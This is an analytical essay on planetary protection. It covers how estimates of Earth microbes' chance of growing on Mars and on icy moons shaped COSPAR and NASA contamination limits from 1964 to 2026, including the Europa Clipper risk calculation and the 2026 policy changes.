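Between 1964 and 1978, estimates of the probability of growth (Pg) on Mars varied by as much as a factor of ten billion. The National Academies reported this range in 2006 and saw little scientific basis for such estimates. In 1984 COSPAR stopped basing its policy on the calculation that required them. In September 2026 its planetary protection panel endorsed a proposal to bring the calculation back as an option, and NASA's administrator ordered his agency to adopt the same probability limit.

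### Separate values for three parts of Mars

After the Viking landings, NASA asked the National Research Council, which carries out studies for the National Academies, for a thorough evaluation of Pg. The council's committee reported in 1978. It compared the conditions in which Earth organisms can grow with the conditions that Viking had measured on Mars or that scientists could infer. It then gave an upper limit for Pg in each of three kinds of place:

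- the top 6 cm of ground away from the poles: 1 in 10 billion;
- deeper ground away from the poles: 1 in 100 million;
- the polar caps: 1 in 10 million.

Viking had found signs of strong oxidants in the soil, which are hostile to life as we know it. But both landers were far from the poles and could not show whether the ice caps ever produced liquid water. The committee thought the caps might do so in some seasons and at some times of day, so it set a limit there a thousand times higher than for the surface elsewhere.

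In the National Academies' *Assessment of the 1978 Report*, part of a 1992 study, a later committee describes its predecessors as reluctant to recommend any particular value and calls these values subjective. The evidence from Viking could support ranking the three places from least to most hospitable, but not choosing one in ten billion over one in a hundred million for the surface.

### One lander with five values of Pg

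Suppose a lander has 300,000 spores on its surfaces before treatment, every spore that survives treatment reaches Mars alive and escapes the lander, and the mission's probability of contamination (Pc) may be at most 1 in 10,000. The number of spores that may remain after treatment is then 1/10,000 divided by Pg. In the table, a heating period is the time needed to kill nine tenths of the spores still alive.

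| Pg | Origin of the value | Spores that may remain | Reduction needed | Heating periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Sagan and Coleman | 0.01 | 30 million times | 7.5 |
| 1 in a million | NASA, for Viking | 100 | 3,000 times | 3.5 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1978 limit, polar caps | 1,000 | 300 times | 2.5 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1978 limit, deeper ground | 10,000 | 30 times | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10 billion | 1978 limit, top 6 cm | 1 million | none | 0 |

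Engineers have to sterilise the lander almost as thoroughly as Viking if they use NASA's value for Viking. The 1978 value for the surface lets them launch it straight from the cleanroom, and it could carry three times as many spores and still meet the limit.

The depth of 6 cm matters a great deal here. If the lander buries its spores deeper than that, it needs a thirtyfold reduction again. The landing site matters too. Imagine a lander aimed at the equator that has a 1 percent chance of ending up on a polar cap (an invented and rather high figure). Its average Pg is:

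0.99 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.01 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁹

This is eleven times the surface value, and nearly all of it comes from the unlikely polar landing. The lander is now at three times its limit.

Patricia Sterns, a space lawyer, recounts in *The Scientific/Legal Implications of Planetary Protection and Exobiology* (1999) that the committee's 1978 Pg values removed any need to decontaminate exploratory craft sent to Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus or Neptune. She thought the reliance on Pg was misplaced. In her view, the chance of survival may matter more, because nobody can predict how a surviving organism would interact with native life. This is a reasonable worry about spores, which can stay dormant for a long time until conditions improve. But an organism that never multiplies can affect only its immediate surroundings, so survival alone is a much smaller threat to a planet than growth.

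### Categories in place of a calculation

NASA responded to the 1978 report by looking for simpler procedures that relied less on mathematical models. In 1982 it proposed a new policy to COSPAR, which adopted it in 1984. Until then, a project had to calculate its Pc and show that the result was within its allocation. The new policy introduced the five categories still in use, and a project's requirements now depended on its category. Mars flybys and orbiters went into Category III, with limits on the chance of hitting the planet. Landers went into Category IV, which added active control of the bioburden and, where necessary, partial sterilisation.

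According to the 1992 committee, the main reason for the change was that practically every group that had studied the probabilistic approach, including NASA, had complained about its uncertainty. An engineer could spend months estimating the number of spores on a lander to within a factor of two, then multiply it by Pg, for which experts' estimates differed by a factor of thousands.

COSPAR dropped the biological probability but kept those that engineers could work out from orbits and failure records. Orbiters still had to meet a stated probability of avoiding Mars, and NASA's rules in 2006 still capped the total chance of an accidental impact by anything other than the lander at one in ten thousand. Landers still needed a contamination analysis plan covering many of the old variables, though NASA's planetary protection officer now assigned some of the values instead of leaving projects to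 calculate them.

The categories still depended on a judgement of how likely contamination was. A destination belonged in Category II if there was "only a remote chance" that contamination would jeopardise later exploration, and in III or IV if scientific opinion suggested "a significant chance". If one biologist put the chance at one in a thousand and another put it at one in a million, they might both call it remote. Such wording makes agreement easier, but it also hides a disagreement that the old formula would have exposed.

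### Why the 1992 committee supported the change

The 1992 committee called the categories a significant step forward and wanted NASA to stop calculating Pc. It also judged the probability that an Earth organism would grow on present-day Mars (Pg) to be "essentially zero". This would seem to make the calculation easier, since a lander with a negligible Pg passes any limit.

The committee based its view of growth largely on a NASA workshop about a planned Mars mission called MESUR. The participants thought Pg was probably lower than the 1978 values, because liquid water was unlikely to exist on Mars and, even if it did, the right kind of organism would have to reach the right spot. They did not set Pg at zero, because Mars might have small habitable pockets. Without measurements on Mars or returned samples, scientists were unlikely to learn whether the planet had liquid water near its surface,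 and the committee doubted that even those would settle the question. It therefore saw no use in further estimates.

To illustrate the problem, the committee tried the calculation itself. For each organism aboard, it multiplied three chances:

- surviving the vacuum, temperatures and ultraviolet light of the journey: 10⁻¹ to 10⁻²;
- getting from a carefully cleaned surface into the Martian soil: 10⁻² to 10⁻³;
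- growing there: below 10⁻¹⁰.

It concluded that the product was unlikely to exceed about 10⁻¹⁴, although its own ranges allow 10⁻¹³. With a limit of one in a thousand, the lander could then carry a hundred billion organisms:

10¹¹ × 10⁻¹⁴ = 10⁻³

On a spacecraft with 100 m² of surface, that is 100,000 organisms on every square centimetre. Today's limit for Mars landers is 300 spores per square *metre*. Even if there are a thousand other microbes for every spore, the calculation would allow a lander over three thousand times dirtier than today's limit does. It also gives a single lander the entire old one-in-a-thousand total for Mars. At Viking's allocation of one in ten thousand per spacecraft, the answer falls to ten billion organisms, still far above today's limit.

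The committee presented this as evidence that multiplying so many uncertain factors cannot give a meaningful result. The example does not quite prove that, because if growth is as unlikely as the committee believed, even a heavily contaminated lander would be unlikely to start a colony, and allowing it under the formula would be correct.

The committee's other argument is stronger because it concerns the kind of harm the formula measures. By 1992, laboratory methods could detect single cells, so dead microbes from Earth could ruin a search for Martian life just as living ones could. Pc covers only organisms that multiply, so an agency could know Pg exactly and still not know how clean a lander must be to avoid a false discovery. The committee therefore recommended cleaning every lander and advised against looking for life at any site where an unsterilised spacecraft had already landed.

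Even without a numerical limit, the policy still assumed that Earth microbes were unlikely to spread on Mars. Otherwise it would make no sense to let most landers skip Viking's heat treatment. Sterns complained that the rules had been relaxed in a "virtual scientific vacuum", with no new measurements from the surface of Mars in over twenty years. The complaint holds for the decisions of 1984 and 1992, which relied on much the same Viking data that the 1978 committee had used. By 1999 it was no longer strictly true, since Mars Pathfinder had landed in 1997.

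### What COSPAR lost with the calculation

Under the category rules, a project knew at the start what it had to do, and the later spore limits gave it something to measure. One loss was COSPAR's running total of contamination risk. When Mars had a total risk budget of one in a thousand, every mission left less for the next. Under the spore limits, the twentieth lander may carry as many spores as the first, and no project has to work out how much it adds to the risk from the others.

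The rules also took longer to reflect what scientists learned about Mars. In the old equation, evidence of water would have raised Pg and tightened the requirements for any lander that could reach it. Under the category system, COSPAR had to write a new rule, and it did not create one for the special regions until 2002. A project also could not get credit for a dry landing site or for hardware that retains its microbes. Such a lander has the same spore limits as one that sheds spores freely a short distance from a special region.

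The most serious difficulty was with spacecraft unlike Viking. A lander at the maximum density of 300 spores per square metre reaches the maximum total of 300,000 when it has 1,000 m² of surface, so one with 10,000 m² would have to be ten times cleaner per square metre. In Benardini, Lalime and Spry (2026), *Enabling Mars Exploration Through a Risk Informed Decision Framework*, NASA's planetary protection office told COSPAR that the present rules were not sufficient for robotic missions with more than 1,500 m² of surface, for crews, or for missions that make supplies from Martian materials. For robots, size may be easier to deal with than the spores inside a vehicle's materials and the labour of sampling it. The Curiosity mission averaged only 22 spores per square metre, and at that density a vehicle could have over 13,000 m² of surface before it reached 300,000.

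A crew cannot meet a spore limit, because a human body carries roughly ten trillion bacteria or more and cannot be sterilized by heating at 112°C for 40 hours. Suppose a crew releases a millionth of one person's bacteria, or ten million cells. By the old formula, the mission's Pc would be within one in ten thousand only if each cell's chance of growing were below one in 100 billion, a tenth of the 1978 limit for the Martian surface. The chance might be that low, since most of the bacteria that live on people are poorly suited to Mars. But an agency that wants to send people has to make some argument of this kind, because it cannot stop them from releasing bacteria.

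### The route back to a probability

Astrobiology's *Less Restrictive 'Bioburden' Rules Would Make Some Mars Missions Simpler* describes a 2021 report by the National Academies. The report found that missions digging no deeper than a metre could have more relaxed contamination limits where underground ice was patchy or absent, because Earth microbes would probably not multiply there. These missions would still have to keep a safe distance from caves and other openings. SpacePolicyOnline's *National Academies* quotes Amanda Hendrix, who co-chaired the committee, as saying "we didn't go there" about how many spores such a mission might carry. The committee, which considered only robotic missions, suggested that NASA could manage the risk in four steps instead of relying on a spore count before launch.

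COSPAR gave missions a little more flexibility in July 2024. Its revised policy used the term "guidelines" instead of "requirements", and a new statement said that missions could tailor these guidelines as long as they met the policy's objectives (COSPAR, 2024). In December 2025, the National Academies' planetary protection committee discussed a "paradigm shift" towards performance-based rules, with astronauts treated as possible carriers of contamination in both directions (*CoPP Meeting December 2025*).

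COSPAR's 2026 slides describe the next step as a policy "reintroducing a probabilistic approach" to leave room for creative solutions for crewed missions. COSPAR's panel had not yet agreed on this policy, and was also considering whether to drop the separate rules for missions that look for life. In a March presentation, *Office of Planetary Protection Update* (Benardini, Lalime and Spry, 2026), NASA's planetary protection office proposed only to extend its rules for robotic missions to crews, with editorial and minor technical changes. Those rules were due to expire on 24 September.

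### Two decisions announced on 29 September 2026

On 29 September, COSPAR's panel endorsed its proposal, and the directive from Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, appeared in public. Cowing (2026), in *COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update*, reproduces COSPAR's announcement. The two decisions use the same number in different ways:

| | COSPAR's proposal | NASA's directive |
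|---|---|---|
| Limit | 1 in 10,000 per mission | 1 in 10,000 per mission |
| Event | "a contamination event" | Exposing a world to Earth life that could survive and multiply |
| Period | 50 years | None stated |
| Destination | Mars | Worlds of interest that NASA explores |
| Role | An alternative to the existing rules | A baseline while NASA reviews its requirements |

Under COSPAR's proposal, a project could either use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to show that it met the limit or follow the existing rules. This is convenient for designers, but a project will choose the easier route. If Pg were one in a million, the PRA route would allow a lander only 100 organisms, assuming that all of them got out. The project could instead follow the existing rules and land with 500,000 spores, which by the same formula would have about a 40 percent chance of contaminating Mars. The two routes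 offer the same protection only if each spore's overall chance of starting a colony is about 2 in 10 billion. If the true chance is higher, the existing rules allow more risk than the PRA route does, and if it is lower, the PRA route allows landers to carry more spores than the existing rules do.

COSPAR's limit also applies to each mission, and the announcement sets no cap on the number of missions. Ten missions that just met the limit could together have a risk of one in a thousand. That was once the total allowed for all countries over twenty years, and it is still COSPAR's limit for the contamination of a planetary body. A hundred missions could bring the total to about one in a hundred. An agency planning frequent cargo flights to support a crew could fly that many missions well within 50 years.

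Isaacman exempts missions that are actively looking for life in their target regions, which keep their existing requirements. The 1992 committee had asked for clean landers partly to protect later missions, but the exemption does not help a life-detection mission that arrives after a dirty lander. A limit on organisms that could survive and multiply also leaves out dead cells, which were the committee's main concern. Surprisingly, though, Isaacman states in the directive that NASA's objective is "to further reduce this threshold". If he means this literally, the agency will eventually aim for a stricter probability than one in ten thousand.

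COSPAR's proposal still needed approval from its Bureau. According to COSPAR, the Bureau approved the previous revision a month after the panel endorsed it. No approval of this one seems to have been announced by 5 December 2026. Isaacman gave NASA's planetary protection officer until December to recommend how to implement the changes, and those recommendations had not appeared either.

Public criticism was also scarce, and none seems to have come from well-known astrobiologists. In a Hebrew article, *לקראת משימות מאוישות* (2026), or "Towards crewed missions", the science journalist Avi Blizovsky asks how anyone will validate the models and how well their data represent real conditions on Mars. He also cites estimates from the European Space Agency that planetary protection makes up at most about 5 percent of the cost of landing its Rosalind Franklin rover, and less than 1 percent of the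 cost of its Trace Gas Orbiter. By these estimates, looser rules would save an ordinary robotic mission little, so the case for changing them rests mainly on crewed missions and very large vehicles.

### Whether the limit is "original"

In the directive that Cowing reproduced, Isaacman orders "a return to the original performance-based probabilistic limit" of one in ten thousand per mission. The number comes from 1964, but COSPAR then applied it to the chance that a lander carried a living organism. On Sagan and Coleman's assumptions, that meant a chance of contamination of about one in a million, a hundredth of what the directive allows.

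The limit is much closer to Viking's allocation of one in ten thousand per spacecraft, which applied to contamination itself. Viking's allocation was a share of a fixed total for Mars, but Isaacman has brought back the limit per spacecraft without the total. Nothing in the directive shows that its drafters had Viking in mind, and they may have read the 1964 number as a limit on contamination, as others had since 1965.

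NASA's timeline of this history, in Benardini and colleagues' January presentation, begins with "COSPAR establishes 10⁻⁴" in 1964 but omits the event to which the number applied. The number appears again under 2007, when the National Academies recommended it as a limit on Pc per mission, but only for destinations other than Mars. A reader could easily take the two entries for a single limit with a continuous history.

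Isaacman also writes that COSPAR simply took its threshold from what dry-heat sterilisation could achieve in the 1960s. There is some truth in this, since the scientists who proposed the 1964 limits wanted them to be achievable, and NASA had approved a heat treatment the year before. But they calculated the number from the risk they would accept for the whole exploration of Mars. The heat method doesn't explain why the limit was one in ten thousand, because one more heating period makes the chance of a survivor ten times smaller. Heat treatment also had nothing to do with COSPAR's other limit that year, on accidental impacts by unsterilised craft.

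If Isaacman were right that the limit of one in ten thousand reflected only what ovens could do in 1964, the case for his own order would be weaker, because the number would be no guide to how much risk is acceptable in 2026. The directive gives no other argument for the number, so the number's authority comes mostly from its age.

Isaacman also places NASA at the close of "the original 50-year" period of biological exploration, but COSPAR's first formal period lasted twenty years and ended in 1988. According to COSPAR's slides, planners in the early 1960s chose twenty years because they expected about a hundred missions. Isaacman may be counting from Viking's launch in 1975, which would put the end of a 50-year period in 2025.

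### What scientists now know about growth

The old probability limit returned while scientists were still working on the quantity it depends on. In late August, NASA invited applications for an outside group called M-FORCE. According to *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team* (Cowing, 2026), the group was to use over sixty years of data to update the assumptions behind contamination rules for Mars orbiters and ordinary landers, test how well cleaning before launch works, and reassess the ranges for release, survival and growth. NASA planned for the group to work from September to November and promised to publish its report.

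Isaacman issued his directive less than three weeks after applications closed. In late October, Cowing (2026) reported in *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* that the group had met in Cleveland and would give Isaacman its findings "in the coming weeks". Its eight outside members include specialists in microbes, the Martian atmosphere and international law. NASA does not seem to have published the group's findings by 5 December. The findings could still change how projects calculate their risk, but Isaacman chose the baseline limit before he had the group's advice.

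The number of organisms the limit allows depends almost entirely on what such a group decides. If release is assumed to be certain and the probability of growth (Pg) is Sagan and Coleman's, a limit of one in ten thousand allows an average of a hundredth of an organism per lander. Under the 1992 committee's sample calculation, the same limit allows ten billion organisms. That is a trillion times as many, so an agency could keep the same limit for decades and still go from sterilising everything to cleaning almost nothing.

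The most recent evidence concerns how far spores travel. Cowing (2026), in *Dispersal of Bacterial Spores Away From Spacecraft on the Martian Surface*, carries the summary of a modelling study in the *International Journal of Astrobiology*. The researchers imagined that a landing throws 100 living spores 100 metres into the air. They assumed that every spore stays alive while it settles, lies on the ground and gets picked up, then calculated the chance of finding one in a later sample of about 2 cm²:

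| Wind | Distance from the landing | Chance of one spore in a sample |
|---|---|---|
| None | Within 10 m | Up to about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 m/s | 20 m | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 m/s | 500 m | 5 in 100 million |
| 10 m/s | 7,000 m | At most about 1 in a billion |

A rover that drives at right angles to the wind avoids the plume, unless vibrations from its own arm shake off more spores. The researchers conclude that spores scattered in this way are very unlikely to cause a false discovery of life. Their results give some support to the 1992 advice to stay away from old landing sites, and suggest that a few hundred metres may be far enough.

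The choice of 100 spores matters, though, because the chances rise roughly in proportion to the number released. Mars 2020 reported 38,600 spores on its landed hardware. If a landing threw all of them into the air, an extreme assumption, the chance of finding at least one in a sample from the worst spot would rise to about one in three. At 500 metres in a light wind, the chance would still be only about 2 in 100,000. The model covers only a single burst at landing, but wind could keep removing spores from a lander for years.

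None of this bears on Pg, since the model assumes that spores survive and does not cover whether they multiply. There is still little evidence on growth apart from Nattermann and colleagues' tests on two known strains. *Planetary Protection Knowledge Gap Closure Enabling Crewed Missions to Mars* (Spry, 2024) reports on workshops whose participants considered planetary protection for a crewed mission feasible once researchers had established how Earth microbes escape, travel and survive on Mars. Benardini and colleagues' January 2026 list of next steps still includes "Probability of growth?", written as a question. They suggest starting with temperature and the availability of water, the two conditions that already define a special region.

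## Europa and Enceladus: a one-in-ten-thousand limit for hidden oceans

When Mars landers had to meet only spore limits, missions to some icy moons had to show by calculation that their probability of contamination (Pc) was below one in ten thousand. Europa, a moon of Jupiter, probably has an ocean of salt water under its ice. Scientists think Enceladus, a small moon of Saturn, has one too, because it vents water vapour and ice from cracks near its south pole.

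The different treatment began with a task group that advised NASA on Europa in 2000. A microbe that reaches a damp pocket on Mars may never leave it, but the descendants of a single organism could spread through a global ocean. According to the National Academies' *Recommended Planetary Protection Strategy for Europa*, a majority of the group therefore wanted every mission to keep the chance of contaminating the ocean with a living organism below one in ten thousand "at any time in the future".

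Two minorities disagreed. One thought the Mars categories would be adequate for Europa, with extra tests for radiation-resistant microbes. The other thought an Earth organism's chance of growing on Europa was "indistinguishable from zero", because it would have to survive cold, dryness and radiation on the way and then thrive in salt water under enormous pressure. The majority put that chance at one in a million.

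The ocean argument explains why a single organism matters, but not why the limit should be one in ten thousand. If contamination could spread further than on Mars, the loss would be greater, and one would expect a stricter limit. The group took the number from COSPAR's 1964 resolution, where it had applied to a living organism aboard a lander. When the same limit applies to an organism in an ocean under kilometres of ice, a spacecraft can carry many millions of microbes and still meet it. The group saw this as an advantage, since designers could count on Jupiter's intense radiation to kill some of the microbes.

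### What the limit covers, and for how long

COSPAR adopted the limit for icy bodies in March 2011. McCoy, DiNicola and colleagues quote NASA's version in *Europa Clipper Planetary Protection Probabilistic Risk Assessment Summary* (2021). It caps the chance of "inadvertent contamination of an ocean or other liquid water body" at one in ten thousand per mission. NASA counts a single living microbe from Earth reaching liquid water as contamination, whether or not it can grow there. In 2012, however, the National Academies described COSPAR's limit as covering a microbe "that is able to grow" at the destination. If a microbe that reaches the water has a one-in-a-million chance of growing, the second definition is a million times less strict.

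The period the limit covers has changed more than the limit itself. The National Research Council's *Assessment of Planetary Protection Requirements for Spacecraft Missions to Icy Solar System Bodies* (2012) replaced "any time in the future" with 1,000 years. Its committee thought 100 years was too short, because missions to the outer planets take decades, and saw no sound case for 10,000 years or more. The committee said its choice of 1,000 years was arbitrary.

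The committee also looked for the reasoning behind the one-in-ten-thousand limit. It could not come up with its own and found none in the historical literature, although Sagan and his co-authors had described in 1967 how the Florence group arrived at the number. One alternative was to require that spacecraft be less likely to contaminate a moon than meteorites carrying microbes from Earth. That standard would not have been arbitrary, but the committee feared that it might rule out exploring icy bodies. It kept the old number because Viking and the Jupiter orbiter Juno had shown that projects could meet it, and because a new one would have distracted from problems with the method of calculation.

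The committee checked the limit against the number of missions and said that the two multiplied together must come to less than one. It said that a limit of one in ten thousand is consistent with a 1,000-year period if each body receives at most one mission per decade. Those hundred missions, each at the limit, would have a combined risk of about one in a hundred, ten times the old total for Mars. Requiring only that the product be less than one is much weaker, because it would allow nearly ten missions a year, enough to make contamination more likely than not by the end of the period.

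### A sample calculation that depends on one dose

The task group of 2000 showed how a project might calculate Pc in the National Academies' *Calculating the Probability of Contamination, Pc*. It used a longer version of the Sagan–Coleman formula and sorted microbes into four types by their resistance to radiation. Nearly all the risk came from the hardiest type, which includes the bacterium *Deinococcus radiodurans*:

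| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hardy cells aboard that would grow in a laboratory | 150,000 | Arbitrary share (0.1 percent) of all such cells |
| Living cells for each one that would grow in a laboratory | 1,000 | Studies of soil and sediment |
| Chance of surviving the cruise | 1 in 2 | Assumption |
| Chance of surviving 7 megarads of radiation | 1 in 100,000 | Estimate based on laboratory tests |
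| Chance that the spacecraft lands at a geologically active site | 1 in 10 | Deliberately high |
| Share of the spacecraft that ice shields from further radiation | 1 in 2 | Assumption |
| Chance of surviving and multiplying in the ocean | 1 in a million | Guess |

The product is 3.75 in 100,000. The other three types bring the group's total to 3.8 in 100,000, so the mission is within the one-in-ten-thousand limit.

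A dose of 7 megarads is over ten thousand times what would kill a person, but these microbes are so hardy that the exact dose matters. By the group's figures, one in a thousand of them survives 6 megarads, which would put the mission at nearly 40 times the limit. At 8 megarads, the total probability of contamination falls to about one in ten million. A difference of one megarad either way can change the result by a factor of a hundred or more. The group offered the calculation only as an illustration.

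### The 2012 case against multiplying

The 2012 committee wanted NASA to stop calculating the probability of contamination by multiplying such factors together. It thought that nobody could estimate most of the factors to within several powers of ten, except possibly the chance of landing at an active site. The estimate of the number of microbes aboard could by itself be wrong by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, which would make the final probability wrong by at least as much.

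It also objected that the factors depend on one another. The sample calculation has separate factors for surviving the cruise and surviving Jupiter's radiation, but many of the microbes that die on the cruise would have died of radiation later anyway. If a tenth of the microbes survive each stage, multiplying gives one survivor in a hundred, but if the same tenth survives both, the right answer is one in ten. Microbes on the same spacecraft also share a landing site. Harrison and North had pointed out this form of dependence for Mars.

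These errors can understate or overstate the risk. Overestimating how many microbes die makes a dirty spacecraft look safe. Assuming that every survivor will grow can lead to cleaning requirements that engineers cannot meet.

COSPAR's list of factors was also open-ended. Juno met the limit for Europa only after its analysts added a factor for the chance that organisms would survive a high-speed crash there. Adding it was reasonable, since such crashes do kill microbes. *Europa planetary protection for Juno Jupiter Orbiter* also describes other safeguards, including a plan to end the mission by steering the craft into Jupiter's atmosphere. But no such factor can be greater than 1, so adding one can only lower the estimated risk or leave it unchanged, which gives a project that is over the limit a reason to look for more.

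### Seven questions in place of a product

The committee proposed that mission planners answer seven questions on the basis of current data:

1. Does the destination lack liquid water?
2. Does it lack any of the chemical elements that Earth life needs?
3. Are its physical conditions beyond what Earth life is known to tolerate?
4. Does it lack an accessible source of chemical energy?
5. Is the chance that the spacecraft contacts a habitable environment within 1,000 years below one in ten thousand?
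6. Would a lack of complex nutrients prevent dried-out, irradiated microbes from surviving?
7. Would heating the spacecraft at 60°C for 5 hours eliminate every kind of microbe that could multiply there?

A "yes" to any of the first six questions means the mission needs only routine cleaning and monitoring, and a "yes" to the seventh requires only the mild heating. If all seven answers are "no", the project must heat the whole spacecraft above 110°C for 30 hours or consider cancelling the mission.

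This avoids much of the trouble with dependence. If a moon has no liquid water, it doesn't matter whether cruise survival and radiation survival are correlated. Planners also don't have to estimate the probability of growth.

The sequence still contains probabilities. The fifth question includes the old limit, and answering it for Europa requires multiplying the chance of a crash by the chance that debris reaches water. The other questions require a scientific consensus but don't specify how confident scientists must be. If they are 99 percent sure that a moon has no liquid water, they will probably answer "yes", and the mission needs no further precautions. The remaining 1 percent chance of water is a hundred times the limit. Even if there were water, contamination would require several more steps, but nobody has to estimate their probabilities.

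Asking the questions separately also wastes partial evidence. A spacecraft might have a two-in-ten-thousand chance of reaching habitable water, and biologists might see a one-in-a-thousand chance that anything aboard could grow there. If the second figure holds for a craft that has reached water, Pc is two in ten million. Under the sequence, the spacecraft narrowly fails the fifth question, and the biologists may not be sure enough to answer "yes" to any of the others, so it has to be heat-treated. The committee could reply that nobody can know a number like one in a thousand. That is a good reply for growth, but a weaker one for crashes and geology, where engineers and geologists have more evidence.

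### Europa Clipper's calculation

NASA launched Europa Clipper in October 2024. From 2030 it is due to orbit Jupiter and fly close to Europa 49 times without landing, so it can contaminate the moon only if it fails and crashes. McCoy and colleagues describe the probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) that JPL built to show compliance. For each manoeuvre, the model multiplies three probabilities, and it then adds up the results:

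Pc = Σ P(impact) × P(resurfacing, given impact) × P(survival, given impact and resurfacing)

Each probability is conditional on the events before it, which answers one of the 2012 committee's objections.

For the chance of impact, engineers estimated how likely the spacecraft was to fail after each manoeuvre and simulated where it would then drift. For resurfacing, they divided Europa into squares of one square kilometre and estimated how many would receive debris, since a crash at a shallow angle can scatter fragments widely. Europa has few craters, so its surface must be young by geological standards, between about 20 and 200 million years old on average. If each square renews itself at random once every *T* years on average, the chance that at least one of *A* contaminated squares does so within *t* years is:

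1 − e^(−At/T)

If debris lands on 1,000 squares of a surface with an average age of 65 million years, the chance that at least one of those squares is renewed within 1,000 years is about 1.5 percent. The model treats any such renewal as immediate contact with liquid water, although the debris might actually take far longer to reach the water or never get there.

The chance of survival is the chance that *at least one* organism survives. If *N* organisms each have a chance *s* of surviving, that is 1 − (1 − s)^N. If a hypothetical electronics box carries a billion microbes, each with a one-in-a-million chance, about a thousand survive on average, so at least one almost certainly survives. Reducing the number of microbes a thousandfold still leaves a 63 percent chance that at least one survives.

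The project's results at its critical design review in December 2020 were:

| | Best case | Best estimate | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | 0.42% | 1.25% | 2.43% |
| Resurfacing, given impact | 0.0066% | 0.27% | 3.5% |
| Survival, given both | 70% | 68% | 98% |
| Pc | 0.02 in 100,000 | 2.25 in 100,000 | 82 in 100,000 |

The best estimate is well under the limit of 10 in 100,000, but the worst case is eight times the limit. The worst case combines pessimistic inputs at every step and deserves little weight. But if an analyst gave it a 10 percent chance of being right and the best estimate a 90 percent chance, the weighted average would be just over the limit. NASA sets no required level of confidence for meeting the limit, and it accepted the best estimate as showing compliance.

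### What made Clipper pass

Biology hardly affected the result. Even if survival were certain, the best estimate would be 3.3 in 100,000. According to McCoy and colleagues, meeting the limit by sterilisation alone would have required reducing the number of microbes ten-trillion-fold before launch, a billion times more than Viking's heating achieved. Most electronics and optics could not withstand that much sterilisation. The project did not try to show that debris reaching water would be sterile.

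Clipper still had cleanliness limits. The project borrowed them from Mars missions, allowing 300 spores per square metre on most hardware and 1,000 on some of the rest. With about 7,500 m² of surface, the spacecraft could have carried over two million spores, several times the limit for a Mars lander. The project calculated that carrying a tenth as many would have made almost no difference to the risk of contaminating Europa.

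Geology was decisive, as resurfacing lowered Pc by a factor of almost 400 in the best estimate. This reduction depends on a mix of evidence, modelling and convention. The age of the surface is estimated from crater counts. The spread of debris comes from impact models. It was among the most influential inputs and also among the least certain, because nobody knows the mechanical properties of Europa's ice. The size of the squares is an assumption. If the 1,000 squares in the example above always renewed themselves together, the chance of resurfacing would be 1.5 in 100,000 instead of 1.5 in 100, so JPL's choice of small, independent squares was cautious.

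The committee's 1,000-year period is purely a convention, but it did more to make Clipper acceptable than any cleaning could have. The project counted only resurfacing before the year 3000, and DiNicola (2026), in *Modeling the Forward Probability of Contamination (PC)*, calls defining this period "imperative" for Clipper. With a period of 10,000 years and everything else unchanged, the best estimate would be more than twice the limit. Under the 2000 standard of "any time in the future", every contaminated square would eventually be resurfaced, and the project would have had to show that radiation had killed every organism first.

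The first full calculation gave a Pc above the limit. *Protecting ocean worlds* describes a workshop that NASA and JPL held in November 2018 to check the model and agree on its inputs. Pc was then 15 in 100,000. The outside experts thought several inputs were too pessimistic, and the project changed three: how debris maps onto the squares, the angle at which a crashing spacecraft ricochets, and the radiation dose that counts as sterilising. Pc then fell below the limit, and NASA and JPL signed a memorandum on the agreed inputs.

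Relaxing assumptions after a failed result invites suspicion, especially about the dose. The new value was 2.5 megarads, which the medical industry commonly uses, but the task group had estimated in 2000 that a tenth of the hardiest microbes survive 4 megarads. The choice of dose matters little, because Clipper's best estimate meets the limit even if every microbe survives. The two changes about debris are harder to judge because no experiment on Europa can check them. Outside specialists reviewed the inputs, which was a sensible precaution, but they knew which answer the project needed.

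NASA now separates the two kinds of judgement. In their January slides, Benardini and colleagues make the project responsible for what it can control, such as reliability, trajectory and cleaning, and NASA's science community responsible for judging what happens after a spacecraft hits the ice. This should make it harder for a project to choose geological assumptions that help it meet the limit. It also means that engineers can do everything asked of them and still miss the limit because geologists revise an estimate.

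The model was useful for more than proving compliance. JPL also applied it to a proposed Europa lander, whose designers had planned a system to incinerate the lander at the end of its mission. DiNicola reports that the lander did not need this system to meet the limit, and that a significant part of the risk came from a rocket motor the lander would drop during descent. A spore limit for the lander would not have revealed this. JPL is now adapting the model for Mars.

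Enceladus would be harder to model because its surface varies so much in age. Some plains are billions of years old, but a spacecraft that fell into one of the active cracks might reach water almost at once. If an orbiter carrying surviving microbes had a one-in-a-thousand chance (an invented figure) of ending up in a crack, its contamination risk would be ten times the limit, however old the rest of the surface was.

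### Why the number survived

Clipper in effect passed the committee's fifth question on its best estimate, which put the chance of a crash followed by resurfacing at 3.3 in 100,000. The worst case, 84 in 100,000, would make the answer "no". The yes-or-no format would have removed the survival factor, which barely affected the result, but the answer would still have depended on the uncertain geology.

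COSPAR and NASA do not seem to have published their reasons for leaving the seven questions aside. COSPAR had settled on the probabilistic approach before the committee met. In its letter requesting the study, reprinted by the National Research Council, NASA wrote that participants in COSPAR's workshops wanted to keep this approach because it could accommodate many different kinds of icy body. This is a fair point in its favour, since a single limit can apply to both a flyby of Europa and a lander on Titan, even though the calculations have little in common.

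### COSPAR's 2026 policy for icy worlds

The policy COSPAR published in January 2026 keeps the one-in-ten-thousand limit and the 1,000-year period but changes where they apply. Previously, only Europa and Enceladus were in the stricter categories by default. Now every "icy world" is, meaning any nearly round body whose outer layer is mostly water ice. The list includes Ceres, in the asteroid belt, although parts of its surface may not be mostly ice.

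A project can move its mission into the less strict Category II by showing that the chance of *any part of the spacecraft* reaching a place warmer than −28°C within the period is below one in ten thousand. If it can't, it must show that the chance of a *living organism* reaching such a place is below the same number, whether the mission is a flyby, an orbiter or a lander. The first test closely resembles the 2012 committee's fifth question, so COSPAR now applies a yes-or-no test before the old calculation.

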